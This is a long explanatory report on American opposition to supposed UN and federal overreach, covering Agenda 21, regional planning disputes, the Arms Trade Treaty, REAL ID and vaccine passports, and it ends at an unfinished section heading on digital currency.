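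Knoxville still has a climate policy. According to the City of Knoxville's *Climate Change*, its council voted unanimously in 2019 to halve the municipal government's emissions by 2030 and cut the whole community's by 80 per cent by 2050, both from 2005 levels, in line with the Paris Agreement. Governments negotiated that agreement under a UN treaty, so the city's goals are unusually easy to trace to the UN. But an emissions goal does not by itself restrict anyone's property, so the property clause does not apply to it. The City of Knoxville's *Our Work* also describes a regional climate plan that the city leads under a federal grant programme. The page does not mention ICLEI, so it does not show whether the city is still a member.

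In 2012, Tennessee's analysts warned that a ban could nullify state and local pollution rules, but they no longer expect much disruption. In April 2025, the Fiscal Review Committee judged that even the bill with the felony clause would have no significant cost, assuming officials would comply and spend the money on something else.

The Birch Society is not satisfied either. In *States, Local Governments Adopt UN "Sustainable Development" Schemes*, Rykowski (November 2026) reported that governments at all levels were still voluntarily adopting parts of Agenda 21 and the 2030 Agenda. A ban on dues was never likely to prevent that. Krause suggested in 2015 that ICLEI may have mattered most at the beginning, when it taught cities what they could do about emissions. By 2023, cities had known that for years.

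## How city planners and sustainability groups responded

In 2010, a candidate for governor of Colorado called Denver's bicycle-sharing scheme part of a UN plot. Michael Schmitz, who ran ICLEI's American branch, recalled in *OpEd* that much of the country laughed (Schmitz, 2012). By the time he wrote this, cities were leaving ICLEI and hostile crowds were filling planning meetings. Planners and sustainability groups responded by publishing corrections, changing their vocabulary and redesigning their meetings, but they disagreed about whether their opponents had a point.

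### Correcting the facts

The American Planning Association issued a fact sheet, *Agenda 21: Myths and Facts*, and a *Glossary for the Public*, which promised that "There is no hidden agenda". Tom DeWeese, who had fought Agenda 21 since the 1990s, quoted the glossary in The New American in June 2013 and complained that planners kept dismissing the UN plan as an "innocuous, 20-year-old document". In *Agenda 21 FAQs* (2017), ICMA, the city managers' association, told officials to ask worried colleagues whether they had read Agenda 21 and to suggest that they read it if they hadn't. ICMA also wrongly said that President Bush had signed the plan.

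The main points of ICLEI USA's *Addressing Agenda 21 and United Nations 'One World' Conspiracies* (2023) are correct. ICLEI USA is an American nonprofit with a board of mayors and county executives, and it cannot give its members orders. It also acknowledges that ICLEI passed local governments' views to the drafters of Agenda 21 and still represents them at UN climate talks. But the paper goes too far when it denies that Agenda 21 has "any bearing" on American land-use decisions. ICLEI's *Local Government Implementation of Agenda 21* describes how local governments, including a few American ones, set up planning processes to carry it out. Those communities took part voluntarily, but Rosa Koire's group, Democrats Against UN Agenda 21, republished a page, *ICLEI when they say local they mean it*, in which ICLEI offered "Leadership in the Local Agenda 21 movement". Readers who found that page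 after reading a flat denial had some reason to doubt the paper's other claims.

Some activists also worried about accuracy. In September 2011, a writer in The New American warned fellow campaigners that officials were laughing at sound arguments because people had misdescribed ICLEI.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether correcting the Agenda 21 claim changes minds. The closest evidence concerns conspiracy theories in general. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported in *Science* that a conversation with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a theory they held by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Participants first explained why they believed the theory, and the chatbot responded to those reasons, which a fact sheet written for a general audience cannot do.

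Officials often did not understand what activists were asking. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, describes a meeting in the city of Dixon where Tea Party members questioned the representative of a regional planning consortium. He did not know what they meant by terms such as "sustainable development", so he gave answers like "I'm not aware of that restriction", which they took as evasive or untrue. The meeting left the city council more divided, and nearly six years later Dixon still had not joined the consortium.

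Other planners and their allies dismissed their opponents instead of trying to persuade them. UNC Charlotte Urban Institute's *No, greenways are not a U.N. conspiracy* described much of the public as living in "an alternative reality where up is down and black is white". In PlaceMakers' *Playing Tea Party*, the planner Nathan Norris wrote that a former president of the American Planning Association had compared the Tea Party to Nazi brownshirts without answering any of its arguments. Norris had once removed a member of his team from a meeting with Tea Party representatives for rolling his eyes. He advised planners to find out whether an objector believed in a UN plot, opposed land-use rules on principle or simply distrusted the government, and to answer accordingly.

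### Changing the vocabulary

The Planning Association also trained its members to use plainer language and avoid jargon that hostile audiences distrusted. Norris told planners not to debate undefined terms such as "sustainability". ICLEI USA now describes its work as building resilience and helping create "healthy, livable, and prosperous communities", although it still mentions climate change and keeps sustainability in its name. It stopped calling itself the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives in 2003, when few Americans had heard of Agenda 21, so that best-known change of name was not a response to the campaign.

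The change went furthest in conservative regions. Ann Foss, a planner in Arlington, Texas, wrote in the 2018 essay collection *Strengthening Planning's Effectiveness in a Hyper-Polarized World* that planners around Dallas and Fort Worth did not mention climate change even at their own regional meetings. She reported that they promoted environmental policies by talking about public health, quality of life and saving money.

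This did not always work. Whittemore (2013), in *Finding Sustainability in Conservative Contexts*, studied the same part of Texas, where officials had presented sustainability mainly as a way to save public money. Some conservative voters still saw it as a threatening outside agenda. Whittemore partly blamed the officials for burying the idea in jargon, mixing it up with other causes and failing to explain why the region needed it. He had made a similar argument in The Atlantic Cities the year before. According to Nettler (2012), in *Why Tea Party Criticism Should Matter to Planners*, he thought that merely denying the conspiracy, which he said the Planning Association advised, was counter-productive. He wanted planners to drop the jargon and name the direct harm residents would suffer without a plan.

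Foss came closest to testing whether rewording a plan helps it survive. In *Divergent responses to sustainability and climate change planning*, she used documents and interviews to compare two cities near Dallas, one that had adopted sustainability plans and one that had been unable to. She concluded that carefully designed public participation and locally relevant arguments could help a city build support. With only two cities, however, she could not separate the effects of wording, participation and local politics. Neither city addressed climate change explicitly or meaningfully.

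Planners who avoid a subject in public may also leave it out of their plans. In a study summarised in LSE's *Although cities often are touted as climate change policy leaders a close*, researchers searched for climate and energy measures in the region's 100 largest cities in 2011. Only 18 per cent had any programme that referred to the subject explicitly. Foss suspected that officials were more timid than they needed to be, because most of the roughly 400 people she and her colleagues surveyed supported action on climate change. But they surveyed people at the state fair, local festivals and a university campus, so the result is weak evidence of what voters who come to council meetings think.

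Activists replied that planners were using new words for the same programme to conceal it. They could cite the planner J. Gary Lawrence, who admitted in 1998 that he and his colleagues avoided mentioning the UN. Dernbach, who thought the campaign had no serious basis, noticed that planners who spoke of sustainable development confirmed the link to the UN to activists, and seemed to be hiding it if they didn't mention Agenda 21.

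The activists' inference is too broad, because a council may replace its street lamps simply to cut the electricity bill. But if a council set a target in order to reduce emissions and told residents that the purpose was to save money, its opponents would be right that officials had misled them, even though they were wrong about the UN. Changing the vocabulary is therefore safe only when the new words give the real reason.

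### Plan Bay Area and the Atlanta sales tax

The best evidence about the meetings comes from Trapenberg Frick's *The Actions of Discontent* (2014), which compares disputes in the San Francisco Bay Area and Atlanta. She interviewed 24 activists, planners, advocates and elected officials, usually for one to two hours, and checked their accounts against documents and websites. In the Bay Area she also watched several heated meetings of 100 to 350 people.

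Plan Bay Area covered nine counties and $292 billion of transport money through 2040, and steered growth towards compact districts near public transport. Regional agencies discussed it at more than 250 public meetings. Opponents believed planners were using the "Delphi" technique to lead the public to a conclusion chosen in advance. The technique was originally a method for bringing people with different views to a consensus. Opponents trained one another to resist it by calling out questions, challenging the population forecasts and demanding definitions of words like "equity".

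The agencies had given the activists grounds for suspicion. They first ran meetings jointly with the Greenbelt Alliance, an environmental group that supported compact growth, and used a computer tool that appeared to steer participants towards that kind of growth. Supporters of the plan later admitted to Trapenberg Frick that this had been a grave mistake. The agencies then replaced staff presentations with a video, partly to leave fewer openings for interruption. They also alerted the police and hired security guards, and officials rarely spoke. These changes may have kept order, but they did not help people who already complained that nobody answered their questions. The agencies later moved to smaller meetings, focus groups and polls. One planner said of the activists that "fifty percent of what they say is right".

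Supporters of the plan answered the property complaint by saying, correctly, that no city had to comply and that looser zoning would let owners build more. But the agencies had also set aside about $14 billion for grants, at least half of it for projects in the compact districts. Activists could reasonably say that cities that refused to allow denser building would lose money.

Critics on the left shared some of these objections. In March 2012 Debbie Baccigalupi, a Tea Party activist, heard James Lee of the Occupy movement tell planners in Oakland that they were leaving people out, and she invited him to lunch. "Occupiers don't believe in private property, and I think that's the big divide", she told the journalist Maureen Nandini Mitra, but she agreed with him about the process. After the agencies adopted the plan in July 2013, the builders' association, a coalition of environmental groups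 and two groups linked to property-rights activists each sued, alleging breaches of California's environmental review law. Their reasons were incompatible. The environmentalists wanted more public transport and protection for poor tenants, while the builders wanted more suburban housing. The agencies settled with both in 2014, and in 2016 an appeals court rejected the case brought by Bay Area Citizens, one of the property-rights groups.

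In Atlanta the two sides agreed on more. In July 2012 voters there rejected a one per cent sales tax by 63 per cent to 37. The tax would have raised $8.5 billion for nearly 160 transport projects, with half the money going to public transport. Just before the vote, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and Tea Party leaders issued a joint statement against the tax and proposed more flexible use of the fuel tax instead. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the measure, because it left out a rail line that Black residents of DeKalb County had long expected. The tax's supporters thought it would have failed even without the coalition, and they were probably right, since the economy was weak and the coalition formed late.

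In a commentary for CP&DR, a newsletter on California planning, Trapenberg Frick listed points on which conservative activists and planning scholars agreed. Both doubted that rail made sense in thinly populated areas, questioned whether big public meetings produced real consultation, and objected to paying for roads through sales taxes. Some Atlanta activists accepted a charge for each mile driven, provided it protected drivers' privacy. Few of these objections depended on Agenda 21, and some Bay Area activists had begun to play down the UN.

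Many planners assumed that the opposition came from national organisers. Robin Rather, who arranged the Planning Association's 2012 poll, called it "highly manufactured", according to Nettler's *Who's Behind the Anti-Agenda 21 Firestorm?* (2012). The videos and slogans did come from national groups, but the activists Trapenberg Frick interviewed said they were unpaid volunteers. The Atlanta opponents had raised about $30,000 locally, while the other side had more than $6 million. Samuel Staley argued in Planetizen's *Tea Parties and the Planning of America* that the opponents were ordinary citizens, some well informed and some not, much like a cyclist who opposes a new road.

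Trapenberg Frick recommended that plans estimate their effects on property rights, public services and long-term costs, that opponents help with the analysis, and that agencies show how public comments had changed the result. This seems better advice than relabelling, because it would give landowners answers they could check. Her study did not test it, though, and it would not satisfy people who reject regional planning on principle. Stephens examined the arguments of 30 local and 8 national Tea Party groups and found that much of their opposition came from a strong preference for individual over collective decisions. He also wrote in 2016 that the conflict was over in most places, so anything planners tried after 2012 may look more successful than it was.

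### The 15-minute city

The dispute revived under another name after the coronavirus lockdowns. In 2016 Carlos Moreno, a professor in Paris, proposed the "15-minute city", in which residents can reach shops, schools, doctors and work within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. The mayor of Paris took up the idea in 2020, and that July C40, a network of big-city mayors, recommended it for the recovery from the pandemic. Opponents in several countries came to believe that governments would confine people to their districts.

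Most of them pointed to Oxford, in England. In late 2022 the county council approved a trial in which cameras on six roads would be used to fine drivers who passed without a permit. Residents could get permits for 100 days a year. Separately, the city council was drafting a plan to bring everyday services closer to people's homes. Critics treated the two proposals as one, and about 2,000 people protested in February 2023. The councils correctly replied that nobody would be confined, since drivers could still reach every part of the city by a longer route. But that reply did not address residents' complaints about the fines and longer drives. The city council later removed the phrase "15-minute city" from its draft plan but still aimed to bring services closer to homes.

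American cities had pursued the same aim without these restrictions. Portland, Oregon, set a goal of "20-minute neighbourhoods" in 2009, years before Moreno's proposal. In 2022 Cleveland's mayor, Justin Bibb, said he wanted his city to be the first in North America to plan around the 15-minute idea. The next year its council relaxed minimum parking requirements for developments near frequent bus and train routes, which gave owners more choice in how to use their land. Critics can fairly answer that officials who want less driving sometimes also make it more expensive. New York began charging most cars $9 to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025, but it did so under a state law that voters can elect legislators to repeal.

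### The 2030 Agenda in American cities

While planners in Texas avoided the word "sustainability", several large cities advertised their connection to the UN. In 2018 New York became the first city in the world to send the UN a Voluntary Local Review, a report on its progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals in the 2030 Agenda. Los Angeles followed in 2019, Pittsburgh in 2020 and Orlando in 2021. These reports mostly linked the cities' existing programmes to the UN's goals. The UN does not approve or enforce the reports, and the federal government has never submitted a national equivalent.

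The reviews weaken the claim that American local planning has nothing to do with the UN, but they also weaken the charge of concealment, because the cities published them. Residents who dislike the goals can read the reports and ask their council which policies it would drop if the goals didn't exist. New York would probably drop very few, because it had written the strategy behind its review for its own purposes three years earlier.

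## Gun owners and the Arms Trade Treaty, 2001–2019

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Unlike Agenda 21, the treaty binds every country that joins it. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest organisation of American gun owners, fought the treaty and the UN small arms programme that came before it. The NRA had a great advantage over the campaigners against Agenda 21, because a third of the Senate could stop the treaty by refusing to vote for it.

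### From a small arms programme to a treaty

In July 2001 governments met at the UN to agree on a programme against the illegal trade in small arms, such as pistols and rifles. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, told them that the United States would reject any measure that abrogated the constitutional right to bear arms. The governments agreed on a non-binding programme that left out restrictions on lawful civilian ownership. The National Rifle Association (NRA) had been accredited at the UN since 1996 and could attend debates there. A review conference in 2006 ended without recommendations, and *International Gun Banners Dealt Blow* (2006), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action (NRA-ILA), gave part of the credit to the concerns of hunters and sport shooters.

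Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of small arms groups launched a campaign for a binding arms trade treaty in October 2003 (Small Arms Survey, 2014). When the General Assembly voted in 2006 to study the idea, the United States cast the only vote against. President Obama reversed that position in 2009, on condition that the negotiators work by consensus. The Arms Control Association (2012), a Washington group that supported the treaty, pointed out that this rule let the United States block any text that crossed its "red lines". The first red line listed in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Trade Treaty* was that the Second Amendment "must be upheld".

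The treaty talks collapsed on 27 July 2012. The day before, 51 senators had warned Obama that they would oppose a treaty that failed to protect gun owners. The American delegation then said it needed more time, as did Russia and several others. *The U.S. Cannot Fix the U.N. Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund 2013), a Heritage Foundation report, argues that critics were wrong to blame the United States. Some supporters of the treaty suspected that Obama wanted to avoid a fight with gun owners before the November election, but the administration never said so.

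At a second conference, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour. According to the Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat's *Treaty Status*, two more countries later explained that they had meant to vote yes, which makes the result 156 to 3 with 22 abstentions. Sovereigntists could fairly say that supporters had presented the consensus rule as a safeguard, then bypassed it when other countries used it. But the United States could still join only by ratifying the treaty.

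### What the treaty requires

The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks and warships to "small arms and light weapons". It regulates their export, import, transit and brokering between countries. A member may not approve a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or one it knows would be used for genocide or war crimes. It must assess the risk of abuse before approving other exports, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". The treaty does not affect sales between private citizens within a country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2023).

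The preamble recognises lawful ownership of certain arms for "recreational, cultural, historical, and sporting activities". It also reaffirms each country's right to regulate arms that stay within its territory. The disputed articles, as printed in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), mix duties with suggestions:

| Article | What a member must do | What the treaty encourages or allows |
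|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run a control system, with a national control list | Apply the treaty to the "broadest range" of conventional arms |
| 8 | Ensure that exporting countries get relevant information on request, under its own laws | Supply end-user documents |
| 10 | Regulate arms brokers, under its own laws | Make brokers register |
| 11 | Take measures to prevent diversion of transferred arms | Share information about traffickers |
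| 12 | Record its exports, and keep records for at least ten years | Record imports, including end users "as appropriate" |

### The fear of a register

The NRA wanted governments to exclude civilian firearms from the treaty. Nothing less would respect the individual right of self-defence, according to NRA-ILA's *United Nations Adopts Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). The association had made its fullest case a few days earlier, in NRA-ILA's *"Undead" U.N. Arms Trade Treaty Lurches Forward Despite Second Failed Conference* (2013). It argued that the preamble has no force of law, while the small arms category includes guns that ordinary Americans own. It also argued that recording the end users of imported firearms in effect creates a register of their owners, which a government might have to share with foreign governments that care even less about privacy. The NRA warned that the brokering rules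 could burden people who occasionally sell a gun from their own collections, and that Germany, Brazil and Italy, which supply many popular firearms, might decide that American gun laws were too weak and stop exporting to the United States.

Gun owners fear registers because a government that knows who has guns can collect them more easily. Pratt's *Written Testimony* (2026), given to a Senate committee for Gun Owners of America, has a section headed "Registration to Confiscation". The fear has some precedent. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the police already knew from their licensing records who had to hand them in.

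But Article 12 does not require the United States to record buyers. Even if the government followed the suggestion to record end users, the record would usually name a company and not the person who later bought the gun in a shop, because American importers ordinarily declare only that they are importing guns for resale. The NRA acknowledged that the treaty only "urges" record-keeping, but still said that the data "would result in a registry". Its point about private collectors is even weaker, because the treaty covers brokering only as part of international trade.

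Other opponents were less careful. The New American mistook the control list in Article 5, which names types of weapon, for a list of owners, and told readers that the government would have to "force gun owners to add their names". The United States already had a control list of this kind. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky predicted a ban on private ownership of semi-automatic weapons, but nothing in the treaty's text supports that prediction.

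### What the treaty might become

Theodore Bromund and John Malcolm of the Heritage Foundation made a better argument in The Daily Signal, the foundation's news site. They called the treaty "a process, not an event", because its members would meet regularly and adopt recommendations for decades. In 2010 Mexico, speaking for itself and eight other countries, had said the treaty should cover transfers inside a country if they might affect other states, as almost any gun sale might. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had described how some countries "upload" norms into the international system and others "download" them into their own laws. He had also called for "supply-side control measures within the United States". *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Moran 2013) reports that the Argentine diplomat who presided over the 2012 talks said people should not see the treaty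 as static.

In another article for The Daily Signal, Bromund and Malcolm suggested how a president could use the treaty without any new decision by the UN. An administration could cite the duty to prevent diversion, they wrote, and then make importers name the final buyer or narrow the definition of the "sporting" firearms that they may bring in. Imports made up about 35 per cent of the market for new guns. A president could have imposed such rules, but did not need the treaty to do so. In 1989 George H. W. Bush used the sporting test in an American statute to ban imports of dozens of kinds of semi-automatic rifle. The treaty would have given a president another justification, much as Rabkin thought the World Heritage listing had done for officials who disliked the mine near Yellowstone.

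If the treaty's members cannot reach consensus on an amendment, three-quarters of those voting can adopt it, but it binds only the countries that accept it. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree, and a member can leave on ninety days' notice. Opponents mostly feared that a conference would recommend a broader reading of the existing text, which these rules do not prevent.

A later meeting on the older small arms programme, begun in 2001, lent some support to gun owners' concerns. According to NRA-ILA's *UN Officials Declare "We Have Lawyers"* (2026), the June 2026 meeting adopted its final document over an American objection, after the chair refused to allow votes on disputed clauses. The document does not bind the United States, but Washington could no longer count on consensus to keep out clauses it disliked from such texts.

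### Why the assurances did not work

The State Department replied that the treaty would bring other countries closer to existing American export controls and would not change domestic gun laws. Thomas Countryman, the chief American negotiator, said in the Arms Control Association's *Advancing the Arms Trade Treaty* that those laws were "strictly for the Congress and the 50 U.S. states to decide". He said that calling control lists a gun registry was a deliberate misrepresentation.

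The American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in a February 2013 paper on the draft text. The paper was not the association's official policy, according to the ABA Journal's *U.S. opponents to Arms Trade Treaty aren't swayed*. It argued that most of the weapons in the treaty fall outside the Second Amendment, that the amendment generally does not cover imports and exports, and that courts had long upheld American rules on both. If anyone thought those rules inadequate, Congress and the executive branch would decide whether to change them. Bromund and Malcolm, in The Daily Signal, accepted the points about exports and most of the weapons. But gun owners who distrusted the Obama administration had little reason to be reassured that it could decide what the treaty required.

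Even if the bar association's centre is right about the Constitution, its conclusion does not address gun owners' fear of a register. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the District of Columbia's basic registration requirement for handguns, so a register does not necessarily violate the Second Amendment. Gun owners' main protection against a national register is a 1986 statute that bars federal agencies from creating one by regulation, and Congress could repeal that statute. Pratt testified about a purely American grievance, the sales records that gun shops must send to the federal firearms agency when they close.

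The wording of the preamble added to opposition to the treaty. It mentions sporting, cultural and historical uses of arms but not personal self-defence, which the Supreme Court had placed at the centre of the Second Amendment in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). The treaty mentions self-defence only as a right of states. Thirty-six senators complained in a resolution that the text did not expressly acknowledge the right to bear arms.

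Negotiators refused the NRA's request to exclude civilian firearms because militias often fight with the same models that shops sell to civilians, and a trafficker could have escaped the rules by calling a shipment civilian. To gun owners, though, the refusal suggested that governments wanted to leave room to regulate civilian guns. Their suspicion grew because the UN vote came while Obama was pressing for new gun laws after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. The Senate rejected wider background checks about two weeks after the UN vote.

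The Senate could have attached its own conditions, since Article 25 allows reservations compatible with the treaty's purpose. Marquette University Law School's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2012) suggested that a reservation could settle the constitutional objection. In 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry proposed a formal understanding that "transfer" meant only international trade. By then opponents had spent more than three years campaigning against any ratification.

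### The Senate and Trump's withdrawal

On 23 March 2013, ten days before the UN vote, the Senate voted 53 to 46 for an amendment by James Inhofe of Oklahoma opposing US membership in the treaty. All 45 Republicans and eight Democrats supported it. The NRA reported the vote as 53 to 45. A chain message examined by the fact-checking website Snopes gave the right number but claimed that the 46 had voted "to give your rights to the U.N.". They had only opposed an amendment to a budget resolution, which has no force of law.

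Kerry signed the treaty on 25 September. He said that export controls of this kind had "not diminished one iota" Americans' ability to exercise their constitutional rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. signs treaty to restrict arms trade* (2013). Senator Bob Corker of Tennessee wrote to Obama that the executive branch could take no steps to implement the treaty without the Senate's consent. On 15 October fifty senators told Obama that they could not give their consent, as the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Treaty Prompts Sharp Debate* reports.

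Obama did not send the treaty to the Senate until 9 December 2016, after Donald Trump had won the election. Bromund (2017), in *A Simple Plan in 2017 for the Arms Trade Treaty*, took the delay as a sign that the treaty had no chance.

Trump announced at the NRA's convention on 26 April 2019 that "we're taking our signature back", and signed a letter there asking the Senate to return the treaty. In July his administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to join the treaty and had no legal obligations from its signature. *President Trump "Unsigns" Arms Trade Treaty* (Galbraith 2019) explains that no president had previously unsigned a treaty while it was before the Senate. The practical effect was small, because a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty is only required not to defeat its purpose.

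The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Defending Our Sovereignty and Constitutional Rights* gave as one reason against the treaty that campaigners had used it to sue Britain over arms sales to Saudi Arabia. This was a fair warning that such treaties can be used in lawsuits, although the case turned mainly on Britain's own export criteria and had nothing to do with private gun ownership.

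The Senate committee took no action on a resolution to return the treaty to the president. The Biden administration was still reviewing its policy in mid-2023 and never reversed Trump's notice. The treaty now has 118 members, including China, and its secretariat lists the United States as a signatory that "no longer intends to become a party". In a January 2026 memorandum published in the Federal Register, Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms trade.

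### How much the NRA changed

The NRA claimed more than four million members in 2013, at least forty times as many as the John Birch Society had at its peak. It took in roughly $350 million that year, compared with a Birch Society budget in 1965 of about $40 million in 2013 dollars. The NRA had run a lobbying arm since 1975, and senators from rural states knew that many of its members voted on guns above all else. It also had a much easier task, because 34 senators were enough to block ratification of the Arms Trade Treaty. The Birch Society needed Congress to take the country out of the UN.

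The NRA would probably have had the votes to block the Arms Trade Treaty without campaigning. To ratify it in 2013, Obama needed all 55 Democrats and independents and twelve Republicans. In December 2012 a UN treaty on disability rights, which had nothing to do with guns and had the support of the former Republican leader Bob Dole, won only eight Republican votes and failed by 61 to 38. Three of those eight Republicans had left the Senate by the time Inhofe offered his amendment. The NRA's influence is clearer in the votes of the eight Democrats who backed the amendment, all from states where guns are popular, but the Arms Trade Treaty would have failed even with their support.

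The NRA probably had more effect on the negotiations than on the Senate. American diplomats entered the talks with a promise to gun owners as their first red line, and the provisions on import records stayed optional. In *Hey, NRA! Hold Your Fire on the Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, a writer sympathetic to gun rights thought earlier drafts might have helped Congress create a more aggressive gun register. He found the final text "pretty weak" on this point and advised the NRA not to bother fighting it.

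## Resistance to digital tracking, from REAL ID to bans on central bank digital currency

The gun owners who fought the Arms Trade Treaty feared being put on a register. State motor vehicle departments already kept records of most American adults, including their names, addresses and photographs. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act to make those records more reliable and have the states share them. The act had nothing to do with the UN, and many of its opponents had no objection to the UN.

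### The states against REAL ID

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended federal standards for driver's licences. The REAL ID Act called for states to photograph every applicant, keep digital copies of identity documents, put a machine-readable code on each card and open their driver databases to one another. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress could not order states to do this. It instead told federal agencies to stop accepting other licences at federal buildings, nuclear power plants and airport security. A state could refuse, but its residents might then be unable to board a plane.

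House leaders attached the REAL ID Act to an $82 billion bill for the military and tsunami relief, so members could not amend it separately. Harper (2014), in *REAL ID*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result a national identity system because it would cover the whole country, tie each name to a face and be hard to live without. That fairly describes how the cards would work, although the states would still issue them. His phrase "surveillance mandate" goes further than the act, which did not require anyone to record where people showed their cards.

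Resistance to REAL ID began in New Hampshire in April 2006, when state representative Neal Kurk warned against giving Washington the power to "enumerate, track, identify, and eventually control" the public. In January 2007, Maine became the first state to refuse to comply. Cost was a large part of the objection. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that the system would cost about $17 billion, of which the states would have had to pay $11 billion.

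Regan and Deering (2009), in *State Opposition to REAL ID*, counted 21 states that had passed a law or resolution against the act. Poorer, smaller and more conservative states were more likely to oppose it, and so were states with a stronger tradition of protecting privacy. By 2012 the total had reached 25, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Yes, States Really Reject Real ID*, but only 15 of those states prohibited compliance by law.

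Civil-liberties groups on the left did much of the detailed work against the REAL ID Act. The ACLU listed 56 problems with the act and found that the draft federal rules of 2007 solved five of them. It thought the final rules were barely better. Its allies included the National Organization for Women, the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the American Conservative Union and Gun Owners of America. This coalition could win in states where a campaign against the UN would have failed. Arizona's Democratic governor, Janet Napolitano, signed a ban on state compliance in June 2008. Seven months later she became secretary of homeland security, responsible for enforcing the act.

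### Seventeen years of deadlines

As the original REAL ID deadline of May 2008 approached, Homeland Security offered an extension to any state that asked for one. Montana refused to ask. Its governor, Brian Schweitzer, wrote that the state would not implement the act, but he described improvements it had made to its licences on its own. The department treated his letter as a request and granted an extension. Schweitzer said he had sent them a horse, "and if they want to call it a zebra, that's up to them". In 2025, Montana also passed the first Right to Compute law.

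In December 2009 the department admitted that 46 of the 56 states and territories would miss the next deadline, and suspended it to avoid disrupting holiday flights. The threat was too severe to carry out. AEI, a conservative research institute, explains that once the department declared a state noncompliant, airport staff would have had to turn away all its residents, even those with acceptable cards. Harper adds that travellers would have blamed the federal government, not their governors.

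State governments were less united than their legislatures' votes suggested. Harper found that motor vehicle officials in Missouri were carrying out parts of the act although state law forbade it. A state government lawyer complained of "a government agency doing whatever the hell they wanted to do". Many states later repealed or softened their bans, according to Biometric Update's *Twenty years later, the REAL ID debate refuses to go away*, and the pandemic caused further postponements unrelated to resistance.

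Airport enforcement of REAL ID finally began on 7 May 2025. In January 2024 only 56 per cent of licences and identity cards in circulation met the standard, according to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints. The TSA's rule, *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025), lets federal agencies phase in enforcement until May 2027. Since February 2026, travellers without acceptable identification have been able to pay $45 for an alternative identity check, according to AAAE's *TSA Shares Additional Information about TSA ConfirmID*.

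Harper had predicted that the act would probably never take full effect, and he underestimated how long the government would keep trying. But the states lawfully delayed it for many years by declining to do work that the federal government needed them to do.

### One licence photograph, two objections

In March 2011 Kaye Beach, an Oklahoma woman, tried to renew her licence without giving the state a high-resolution photograph that face-recognition software could read. She believed the Bible's passage on the mark of the beast warned against joining a "global system of identification and financial control that ties to our bodies", as FindLaw quotes her. The ACLU of Oklahoma discussed her lawsuit as a privacy issue, pointing out that most drivers did not know how much information the photograph contained. *OK Woman's Legal Battle* (Clabough, 2011), published in the Birch Society's magazine,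 added a third complaint, about the influence of international organisations on American law.

The Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group that took up Beach's case, reported her belief that international organisations managed the database of photographs. She was probably referring to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which has Canadian members. The federal rules do take their format for licence photographs from the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. A common format makes it easier to exchange pictures across borders, but it doesn't give anyone abroad access to them. The institute's president, John Whitehead, thought it didn't matter whether people feared the beast or Big Brother, because the government would gain control either way. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled against Beach in 2017.

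### Vaccine passports

In 2021 a vaccine passport was a card or phone app proving that its holder had been vaccinated against Covid-19. New York launched one built with IBM in March, and by September ten states offered some kind of digital vaccination record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Vaccine passports*. The Biden administration declined to create a federal one.

Twenty states, all with Republican governors, prohibited proof-of-vaccination requirements. Ballotpedia's *State government policies about vaccine requirements (vaccine passports), 2021-2022* records that eleven governors acted by executive order and nine legislatures passed laws. The bans differed mainly in whether they covered private businesses:

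- **Utah:** The law restricted only government bodies, which could not require vaccination for a job or for admission to an event.
- **Texas:** Governor Greg Abbott's order also covered private organisations that received public money.
- **Florida:** Governor Ron DeSantis barred public bodies from issuing passports and all businesses from demanding them of customers. He argued, according to the law firm Seyfarth, that passports would create "two classes of citizens".
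- **Alabama:** The state's law had similar rules for government and business, and also stopped schools and universities from adding the Covid vaccine to their requirements, as CUPA-HR's *Vaccine Passport Bans and Apps by State* (2021) shows.

Supporters of the bans on vaccine passports argued that once people grew used to showing an app at a restaurant door, officials could make it check other things. This was a reasonable worry about government apps, but it less clearly justified telling restaurant owners whom to admit, especially in states whose leaders had long defended owners against regulation. Norwegian Cruise Line sued Florida over its ban and won at first, but in 2022 a federal appeals court sided with the state. The coalition against REAL ID also split. The ACLU had warned about digital passports early in 2021, but that September its leaders defended vaccine mandates.

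During the pandemic, sovereigntists came to suspect two more international bodies, the World Economic Forum and the World Health Organization (WHO). In June 2020 the Forum launched a programme for rebuilding economies called "the Great Reset". It also backed CommonPass, a health app that airlines tested that autumn. The WHO advised governments in early 2021 not to require vaccination for international travel, but in August it published technical guidance for digital vaccination certificates. Two years later it adopted the European Union's certificate technology for a voluntary global network.

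Campaigners were right that both organisations had promoted digital health records. But neither could make an American state use them, and the health passports Americans encountered came from their own states, cities and employers. Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee have since named both organisations in laws that deny them jurisdiction.

### What a digital dollar could do

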